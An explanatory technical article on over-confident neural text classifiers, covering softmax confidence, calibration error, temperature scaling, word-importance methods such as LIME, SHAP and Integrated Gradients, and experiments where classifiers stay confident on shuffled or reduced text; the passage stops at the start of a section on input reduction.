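# Over-confident text classifiers and unreliable word-importance explanations

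## How text classifiers produce confidence scores and word-importance explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, for example marking a message as spam or not spam, a review as positive or negative, or a patient note as urgent or routine. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, and with each label they return a probability, which users commonly read as the program's confidence. A network's internal numbers mean little to a reader, so researchers have developed methods that explain a single decision by giving each word a score for its influence. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with the influential words in darker colours.

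Most word-importance methods score a word by how much the classifier's predicted probability falls, or is estimated to fall, when the word is removed. This makes sense if confidence drops when evidence is removed, but often it doesn't. Neural classifiers can stay confident on shuffled sentences and on questions cut down to one word. A heatmap computed from such a classifier may still look clean and convincing.

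### From words to probabilities

The network first splits the text into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector for each, called an embedding, whose numbers are set during training. Further layers then combine the embeddings into one vector for the whole text. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used embeddings of 60 numbers and recurrent networks, which process words one at a time, to do this for sentences from film reviews. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the many similar models that followed it (usually called encoders) process all the words at once, but the last step is the same in both designs.

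In that step the network multiplies the text's vector by a set of weights and gets one number per label, the logit $z_k$. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the largest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. In a classifier with two labels and a logit of 0 for "negative", a logit of 3 for "positive" gives a confidence of 0.953, and a logit of 6 gives 0.998. Raising the "positive" logit from 0 to 3 increases the confidence from 0.5 to 0.953, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05. This flattening of the curve of confidence against logit near 1 is known as saturation.

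The probabilities sum to 1 for any text, and no output is reserved for text that gives no evidence for any label. The closest equivalent is equal probability for every label, which occurs only if the logits are equal. The formula also doesn't account for how often the classifier is right.

The same definition covers newer systems. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) applies it to language models that receive a few labelled examples in their prompt, where confidence is the probability of the favoured label. Some newer models use the word differently. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of a family of "decision models" that return probabilities over declared options without generating any text. These models also return a field named "confidence". In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026)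 worked out that in the open-weight models of this type with fewer than 10 billion parameters, this field is $1 - H(p)/\ln K$, where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread. For one invented patient note, a model gave the label "immediate" a probability of 0.896, which is its confidence in the usual sense, but the "confidence" field was 0.632, which only describes the shape of the distribution.

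### Calibration

A confidence score of 0.95 has to be checked against data before it can be trusted. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $p$, a fraction $p$ of its predictions are right. If a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.95 and 80 are right, its accuracy on those predictions is 0.80, so it is over-confident by 0.15.

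Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number. The tester sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If the 100 predictions above were the whole test set, the ECE would be 0.15. Adding another 100 predictions at confidence 0.65, of which 65 are right, would lower it to 0.075, even though the first group would be just as over-confident.

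Guo and colleagues found that modern networks for images and documents were poorly calibrated, and that the deeper image networks were typically over-confident. Sources disagree about BERT-style text classifiers. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) describes them as poorly calibrated and often over-confident, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes them as well calibrated after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples of the task). Both cite the same 2020 study by Desai and Durrett.

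Judging by measurements from November 2026, much of this disagreement seems to be about what counts as a small error. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports an ECE of about 0.05 for its encoders on texts from their training domain and about 0.06 on other texts. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the training data and by 6.6 points with all of it, so more data did not remove the gap. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) reports that all twelve of its fine-tuned encoders were over-confident before correction.

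The correction in that last case was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number $T$ fitted on held-out data. This does not change accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because the order of the logits stays the same. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. At $T = 1.5$, the confidence of 0.953 from the earlier example becomes 0.881. The fitted temperatures for the twelve encoders were between 1.32 and 1.52, and after scaling, every encoder had an ECE below 0.011.

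Over-confidence on ordinary text is therefore real but moderate, and easy to repair. But ECE is an average over whole, natural texts, and Guo and colleagues assume for their repairs that the training, validation and test texts come from the same distribution. Word scores depend on what the classifier returns when parts of the text are missing. A classifier with an ECE of 0.01 on intact film reviews could still return any level of confidence for a review with its adjectives removed.

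### Five ways to score a word

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the label that the classifier predicts for the full text $x$, which has $n$ words. An attribution method gives each word $i$ a score $\phi_i$.

Leave-one-out is the simplest. It deletes one word, runs the classifier again and records the fall in confidence:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words this way, using the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, use the plain difference given here, for the predicted label. Scores can be negative. In one example from the 2016 paper, a negative review reads "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Removing "revelatory" made the correct label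 more probable, so the word scored −0.90. Leave-one-out needs no access to the model's internals. It takes $n + 1$ runs, $n$ of them on altered text.

In an example of the method with invented probabilities, the classifier predicts "positive" with confidence 0.94 for the review "Slow start, but wonderful and funny".

| Word removed | Confidence in "positive" without it | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
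| Slow | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| start | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| but | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| wonderful | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| and | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| funny | 0.89 | 0.05 |

The ranking looks sensible, but the scores are small because either of the two praising words is nearly enough on its own to keep the confidence high. If removing both lowered the confidence to 0.22, the pair would score 0.72, while their separate scores add up to 0.13. Delaunay identifies this failure to account for redundancy as the method's main weakness, and gives the example of a patient note with two warning signs, each enough to trigger the label "immediate".

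Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} f$ measures how fast the output changes as the numbers in word $i$'s embedding $e_i$ change slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues took the absolute size of these derivatives as the word's importance. For "I hate the movie" all three of their networks put the weight on "hate". They also published a failure. Given "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", their simplest network correctly returned a very negative label while the gradients highlighted only the second clause. The common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding:

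$$\phi_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(x)$$

Gradient times input is a linear estimate of how far the output would fall if a word's embedding shrank to zero, so it approximates leave-one-out. Feng and colleagues used it throughout because it picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive search. Gradient methods need the model's weights, but they score every word with one forward and one backward pass, without running the model on altered text.

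The forecast fails where the curve is flat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient method reports a decisive input as nearly irrelevant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients for this situation. The method starts from a blank input $x'$, for text usually a row of zero embeddings $e'$, moves in a straight line to the real embeddings $e$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

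$$\phi_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

On the toy function, integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993. It needs the model's weights and between 20 and 300 gradient computations. It also depends on the model's behaviour on unusual altered inputs. For example, a point halfway along the line is a sequence of half-strength embeddings that correspond to no words.

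LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It deletes random sets of words, often thousands of times, records the classifier's probability for each damaged text $z$, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to texts closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the scores, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. LIME treats the model as a black box and relies entirely on its outputs for altered text. Its inventors warn that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the text in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. In one of their examples, a classifier that separated newsgroup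 posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A word's score is the change in output when it joins a set $S$ of other words, averaged over every such set:

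$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all words, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. Each fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$ in a random ordering. The invented review shows how this differs from leave-one-out. If we hold the other four words fixed and divide the credit between "wonderful" and "funny" alone, "wonderful" adds 0.08 when "funny" is present and 0.67 when it is absent, an average of 0.375. The same calculation gives "funny" 0.345, so together they receive the whole 0.72.

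This fairness requires many altered texts. A twenty-word text has over a million subsets of words, so Kernel SHAP, the usual black-box version, samples some of them and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the exact solution equals the Shapley values. On the decision models of 2026, Delaunay ran 512 subsets per text in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. The meaning of $v(S)$ is still a problem, because a text classifier has no setting for "word unknown". Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the words that are present, and then approximate it. In practice, the software deletes the missing words or replaces them with a mask token.

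### Completeness and the blank input

Integrated Gradients and SHAP share a property called completeness, which means their scores sum to the output on the text minus the output on the blank input.

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the invented classifier returns 0.50 for "positive" on a blank review, complete scores must sum to 0.44. The leave-one-out scores sum to 0.13, so they are not complete. Gradient times input is complete only for a linear model, and the original form of LIME does not guarantee completeness.

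Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Measured from the reference point (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit. Measured from (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second. Both results are correct, because each divides the change in output from its own reference point. The sum also depends on the model's output for the blank input used as a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a blank on which the model's score is near zero, but no blank can meet this condition for every label of a softmax classifier, because the probabilities always sum to 1. If a classifier happened to return 0.94 for "positive" on an empty review, the same score as for the example, then scores that satisfy completeness would sum to zero for the example, with the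 positive and negative scores cancelling out.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

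People cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the heatmap would not need it. A reader who approves of dark shading on "wonderful" is comparing it with the words they would have picked, and would approve just as much if a program had shaded sentiment words from a dictionary without using the classifier. Conversely, the shading on "Posting" looked wrong but exposed the fault in the newsgroup classifier.

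Measuring whether explanations help people does not show whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no connection to the model's reasoning. The example is extreme, but any correlation between better-looking heatmaps and correct predictions would produce some of the same effect.

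Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness, not as simply faithful or unfaithful, because an explanation is simpler than the model and must lose something. They do not conclude that heatmaps are worthless. Researchers have found it hard to agree on a scale. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that several measures in current use rank the same pair of explanations differently. Two of the most common, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are based on how the model's confidence changes when words are deleted. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) tests legal texts this way. Such tests therefore use the same kind of output as the scores they are meant to check.

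Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Each prediction is explained by replacing the word with a mask token, and the word's score is the classifier's confidence on the word minus its confidence on the mask. The mask never occurs in the sentiment data, so the classifier's confidence on it depends largely on the model's initialization and training settings. People expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, but the confidence on the mask does not reflect this, so it is unclear what the score means. The problem is harder to see in longer texts, but their scores also compare the kind of text the classifier was trained on with a kind it was not.

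## Why classifiers stay confident on meaningless text

Researchers can test how a classifier handles meaningless text by destroying the meaning of real text and running the classifier on the result. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) did this for three tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The other tasks were to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, and whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Most of the experiments used RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, fine-tuned separately on each dataset.

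Gupta and colleagues designed nine text transformations. Three only change the order of the words. Four use the gradient-times-input score to find the words that matter most or least to the prediction, then delete, overwrite or copy those words. One copies the premise and sorts its words. The last, PBSMT, is a statistical translation program trained on too few sentences. It turns a premise into broken phrases typical of one label. In tasks with two texts, the transformations change only one.

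Crowd workers judged 900 altered sentences and 900 intact ones, three workers to a sentence, to check that the altered ones were meaningless. They found 8% of the intact sentences incomprehensible. The table shows their judgments of the altered sentences, along with RoBERTa's response on MNLI, a standard natural language inference (NLI) dataset with three labels.

| Transformation | What happens to the hypothesis | Judged meaningless | Prediction unchanged | Mean confidence |
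|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Words in alphabetical order | 94% | 79% | 95% |
| Reverse | Words in reverse order | 96% | 77% | 94% |
| Shuffle | Words in random order, no original neighbours kept | 94% | 79% | 95% |
| CopySort | Replaced by the premise in alphabetical order | 95% | 91%* | 98% |
| Drop | Less important half deleted | 86% | 69% | 94% |
| Repeat | Less important half overwritten with an important word | 100% | 50% | 90% |
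| Replace | Less important half overwritten with random words | 91% | 63% | 95% |
| CopyOne | Replaced by the premise's most important word | 100% | 80%* | 95% |
| PBSMT | Replaced by the translation program's output | 80% | 57% | 95% |

*Share labelled "entailment", since the original hypothesis is gone.

Mean confidence was 98% on intact pairs and between 90% and 98% on altered pairs, whereas a classifier without evidence should have a confidence of about 33%. If the altered text had no influence on the label, about a third of the predictions would stay the same by chance. In one example, the classifier gave entailment a probability of 0.99 for the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past". After its words were sorted alphabetically, the hypothesis began "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking", and the probability was 0.97.

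Mean confidence on the altered film reviews was 99.1%. Low confidence can be a useful warning on ordinary text. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026), a RoBERTa sentiment classifier was right on 41% of the texts where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 89% of the rest. This warning would almost never appear for the altered reviews, because with a mean of 99.1%, at most about 2% of them could fall below 0.6.

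The design of the network made little difference. Gupta and colleagues repeated the MNLI test on eleven models, and each model kept, on average, about 67% to 76% of its predictions unchanged. A recurrent network kept the most, although that design might be expected to depend more on word order. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa kept slightly more than the smaller ones.

### Shuffled sentences

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) ran a narrower experiment on more tasks. The tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and each has two labels. For classifiers built on BERT and its variants RoBERTa and ALBERT, they kept only examples that the classifiers got right, in equal numbers for each label, so chance is 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example.

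| Task | Still right after shuffling | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 50.7% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| RTE (does the text entail the hypothesis?) | 75.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 83.2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 83.9% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 84.0% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
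| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 89.4% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Except on CoLA, between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same, and confidence fell by only one to three points. Swapping two nouns, which leaves the grammar intact but usually changes the meaning, altered even fewer predictions. One resulting question was "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI pair 100 times, and RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one version of 98.7% of the pairs. This widely quoted figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random guessing with three labels and 100 attempts would succeed at least once for practically every pair. Their comparison with three imaginary classifiers is more informative: one labels all shuffled text neutral, another picks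 labels at random, and a third ignores word order completely. Real models came closest to the third, although shuffling sometimes turned a wrong prediction into a right one. Older recurrent and convolutional networks showed the same insensitivity to word order, as did models tested on Chinese text.

The models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and there seems to be no published repeat of the confidence measurements on newer encoders. Recent results on related questions are mixed. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) tested BERT classifiers that detect signs of depression, and shuffling the sentences of a post had little effect on one group of test sets but a significant effect on another. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) compared a BERT model trained on normal text with two trained on text with scrambled letters. On film reviews the scrambled models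 scored 0.785 and 0.858, against 0.847 for the normal one, but on CoLA, a grammar task, they scored 0.106 and 0.072 against 0.195. This matches the older contrast between sentiment and grammar, but the scores measure the quality of predictions rather than confidence.

### No label for meaningless text

A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these", so it must divide its probability among the real labels even when the text is nonsense.

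*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an experiment on "rubbish class examples", inputs that a person would assign to none of the available classes. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits was given 10,000 images of random noise, and an error was counted whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. With a softmax output, which forces a choice among the ten digits, the error rate was 98.35% and the mean confidence on those errors was 92.8%. When each digit had its own independent yes-or-no output, so that the network could reject all ten, the error rate fell to 68%, with a mean confidence of 87.9%. The forced choice therefore explains part of the problem, but the network still classified most of the noise images as digits when it could reject them.

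CoLA is the exception in the shuffling experiment because it has a label for ungrammatical sentences and training examples of them. Classifiers correctly gave most shuffled sentences that label, with high confidence. Duplicate detection also has a suitable label, because a scrambled question is not a duplicate of a normal one. Yet the classifiers kept 83.2% of their predictions on a set divided equally between duplicates and non-duplicates. Even if the predictions for all the non-duplicates stayed the same, at least 66% of the duplicates must have kept the label "duplicate" after scrambling. The two tasks seem to differ because CoLA's training examples include bad sentences, while the question pairs are mostly well formed. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) found that adding an explicit "invalid" label works for NLI. For the same reason, such a label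 works only when the training data includes examples of invalid text.

### Training keeps raising the logits

Most classifiers learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one training example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.010 when it is 0.99 and 0.001 when it is 0.999. The prediction is right in all three cases, so raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.999 reduces the loss without improving accuracy.

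With two labels, only the margin $m$ between the correct logit and the other one matters:

$$-\ln p = \ln\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

The loss falls as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Suppose a network already classifies every training example correctly, so that every margin is positive. Doubling the weights and offsets of its last layer doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example, and tripling them lowers it further. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss, so training stops only because the steps become tiny, the schedule ends, or a penalty on large weights outweighs the reduction in loss.

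Guo and colleagues connected this to the over-confidence they measured in image networks. Deeper and wider networks fit the training set more easily and were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. During one stretch of a network's training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images rose, which meant that the predicted labels had improved but the probabilities had become less accurate. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, but the effect of the loss follows from the formula. A more recent image classifier, in *ADS-C* (2026), had a median confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

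The larger weights apply to every input, including those that never appeared in training. If an intact review has a margin of 3 and its shuffled version a margin of 1, the confidences are 0.953 and 0.731, and a user could tell them apart. After the last layer is scaled up threefold, the margins are 9 and 3, and the confidences are 0.9999 and 0.953. The classifier is now as confident about the shuffled review as it was about the intact one before the scaling.

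If a uniform stretch of this kind were the whole explanation, temperature scaling would reverse it and solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues tested three calibration methods, including temperature scaling, on MNLI. All three lowered the expected calibration error, from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09, but none noticeably reduced the share of unchanged predictions. This test isn't very informative about temperature scaling, which never changes the predicted label. In a more relevant test, they rejected every text whose confidence after temperature scaling was below a threshold, chosen so that accuracy on intact text stayed within three points of its original value. This caught 58% of the meaningless inputs on MNLI, 36% on film reviews and 29% on question pairs. Confidence falls a little on nonsense, but often by less than it varies among ordinary texts.

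### Nothing in training teaches doubt

The loss is a sum over training examples, nearly all of which are sensible sentences with correct labels. It does not include the network's output on a sentence whose words have been sorted or partly deleted, so training affects that output only indirectly, through what the network learns from the training examples.

In the last layer of a classifier with two labels, the margin is $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the text's vector and $w$ and $b$ are parameters learned in training. The margin measures how far $h$ lies from the boundary between the labels, not how far it lies from the vectors of the training texts. A vector unlike any in training can therefore lie far from the boundary on the "positive" side, and the classifier then returns "positive" with high confidence.

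Goodfellow and colleagues attributed their results on noise to this kind of linear behaviour. A softmax classifier without hidden layers also failed, with an error rate of 59.8% on the noise images, so the problem does not require a deep network. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, had an error rate of 0%. But it generalises poorly, because its units do not recognise a familiar pattern after any significant change. Training the main network on noise also reduced its error rate on noise to zero, but this did not carry over to noise images adjusted by one small step towards a chosen class, on which the network still failed.

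Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the observation mathematically in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The units in a ReLU network pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$.

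Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward in a straight line, and since the number of regions is finite, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$. Unless two rows of $V$ are identical, one logit grows faster than all the others for almost every $x$, and its probability approaches 1:

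$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not help, because they still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues also proved that RBF networks, in contrast, give each of the $K$ labels a probability approaching $1/K$ far from the data.

The theorem does not cover text classifiers because it requires inputs that can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. A text classifier accepts only sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to a maximum length. Each token has one fixed embedding, and no sentence corresponds to that embedding multiplied by a million. BERT also rescales its vectors at every layer and uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, which consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink.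 Its standard classification head limits each number in the text's vector to between −1 and 1 before the last layer, so the logits are bounded.

Shuffled sentences are not far away in the theorem's sense, since they contain the same embeddings as the original in different positions. Their vectors may instead be too close to the original's. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.724 between BERT's averaged vectors for intact and fully shuffled text, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. RoBERTa's averaged vectors changed less than BERT's. Encoders fine-tuned for classification may behave differently, but this suggests that noise images and word salad produce high confidence for different reasons. A noise image can land far out on one side of a boundary, while a shuffled sentence may stay on the same side as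 the original because its vector has not moved far enough to cross.

### How much of the confidence is justified

Some of the altered texts still contain evidence for a label, although Gupta and colleagues treat them all as having no correct one. A review that contains the word "thrilling" is probably positive in any word order, so a classifier that labels the shuffled version "positive" is using real evidence. Crowd workers chose the right label for altered texts 35% of the time on MNLI and 49% on film reviews, which is close to chance. But those figures pool several transformations, including ones that overwrite half the sentence, so they do not show that shuffling alone makes a review meaningless.

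There is good evidence that the words alone, without their order, carry most of the information these tasks need. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) used the language model GPT-2 to search for the most probable order of each sentence's unordered words, then gave the rebuilt sentences to fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Accuracy on film reviews was 91.9% for intact text, 86.0% for rebuilt text and 80.7% for words in random order. On MNLI the figures were 83.7%, 79.4% and 65.5%. Gupta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa only on shuffled reviews, and it classified 92.0% of intact reviews correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training.

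To see which words the classifiers relied on, Pham and colleagues took reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly through five different shuffles and looked up the word with the highest LIME score in a sentiment dictionary. The review was always positive when that word was positive, and negative 94.4% of the time when it was negative. For QNLI, they examined RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, the components that link words to one another, and found 15 that matched similar words in the question and the passage regardless of position. Switching off these 15 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on examples the classifier had got right, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. Shuffling also barely changed the LIME scores on four of the six tasks. If the classifier mostly matches words, LIME scores that stay the same for a scrambled sentence may accurately show which words it uses.

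This defence is weaker where order matters more. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, tested RoBERTa models that had learned from shuffled text before fine-tuning. These models scored 3.3 points lower on average than the normal model on GLUE, and 8.1 points lower on a harder group of tasks. One of those tasks asks whom "he" refers to in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", which a reader can't work out from the words without their order.

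Some of the remaining evidence is an accident of how people built the datasets. In NLI, the label is supposed to depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. But a classifier trained on hypotheses alone reached 67% on SNLI, which has three labels, according to a 2018 result recalled in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026). The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their wording. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that the phrase "nobody is" occurred only with the label "contradiction", probably because negating the premise is an easy way to contradict it. Fact-checking data has the same weakness. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes classifiers that are given only the claim and remain competitive with those that are also given the evidence.

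So a classifier that stays confident on a fragment may be using a weak but real pattern. That pattern is a fault in the dataset or the task, and an explanation that highlights "nobody" would describe the classifier correctly. But weak evidence doesn't justify high confidence. A calibrated classifier that is right on 67% of bare hypotheses should have a mean confidence of 0.67 on them. It could be nearly certain about those with "nobody is", but would have to be much less certain about most of the others.

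By that standard, only part of the confidence on shuffled text is justified. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, the classifiers were right on 84% of shuffled reviews and 83% of shuffled question pairs, with a mean confidence of 0.96 on both. They were over-confident by 12 or 13 points, even though the test included only examples they had classified correctly before shuffling. The gap was about 4 points on RTE, so the degree of over-confidence varies by task.

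Overwriting words widens the gap between confidence and correctness. When a repeated word replaced half of an MNLI hypothesis, RoBERTa kept 49.7% of its predictions. It had been wrong on 12.7% of the intact pairs, so even if the change had corrected all those errors, it could have matched the true label on at most 62.4% of the altered pairs. Its mean confidence was 90.5%, at least 28 points higher, and the evidence left in the text cannot account for that difference.

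Some classifier outputs hardly respond to evidence. In the question-pair task, Gupta and colleagues replaced the second question with a single token copied from the first. RoBERTa labelled 98.9% of these pairs as duplicates, with a mean confidence of 99.9%, although the correct answer was "not duplicates". One pair consisted of "How do I post a question in quora?" and the fragment "ora".

Replacing words with random ones would test more clearly than shuffling whether a classifier uses the words as evidence, because shuffling preserves them. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) used this control on models that solve mathematics problems by reading a written chain of reasoning. With the words of the chain shuffled, the models retained between 62% and 90%. With random words of similar frequency, they scored between 0% and 2.7%, no better than with no reasoning. Those models generate answers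 and are not classifiers, but the same control can be used on classifiers. A classifier that uses words as evidence should lose confidence when they are replaced with random ones, and one that stays 95% confident is responding to something else. Input reduction tests the same thing by deleting words until almost nothing is left.

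## Deleting unimportant words until almost nothing is left

In 2018 Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the word with the lowest importance score from a text, a procedure they called input reduction. If a low score means that a word hardly matters, this should leave only the words the prediction depends on. It typically left one or two words that meant little to people, yet the models gave the same answers as before, usually with high confidence.

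### The algorithm

Let $y$ be the model's prediction for the full text. Input reduction repeats three steps:

1. Score each remaining word by gradient times input, the quick approximation to leave-one-out.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened text. If it still predicts $y$, return to step 1. If not, put the last word back and stop.

Each round needs new scores because deleting one word can change the scores of the others, sometimes drastically.

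The lowest score is often negative, which means that deleting the word raises confidence. In the invented review "Slow start, but wonderful and funny", the search would delete "Slow" first, and confidence would rise from 0.94 to 0.97. Because the search favours deletions that raise confidence, it is not surprising when a shortened text gets a higher confidence than the original. The stopping rule, however, depends only on the prediction, so a deletion that halves confidence is still allowed as long as no other answer overtakes $y$.

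A search that always deletes the lowest-scoring word can stop too early, when deleting the second-lowest would have kept the prediction. To find the shortest possible texts, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once and tries deleting any of the $k$ lowest-scoring words from each:

$$k = \max(1, \min(5, L - 3))$$

Here $L$ is the current length. A text of eight or more words has five candidates for deletion, a six-word text has three, and a text of four words or fewer has one. Beams wider than five gave comparable results.

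Feng and colleagues applied the method to three tasks with two inputs each, shortening one input and leaving the other whole. Only SNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, is a text classification task. There the search shortens the hypothesis and keeps the premise. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. The search shortens the question, and the model has to keep selecting exactly the same span. In VQA, the model answers a question about a photograph, and the search again shortens the question. All three models read text with recurrent networks. Feng and colleagues also report similar results for sentiment analysis and for a trivia game called Quizbowl, but give no figures. They concentrated on tasks with two inputs because a one-word question is obviously too short to answer, whereas in sentiment analysis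 a single word such as "wonderful" can be fair evidence that a review is positive.

### Two questions cut short

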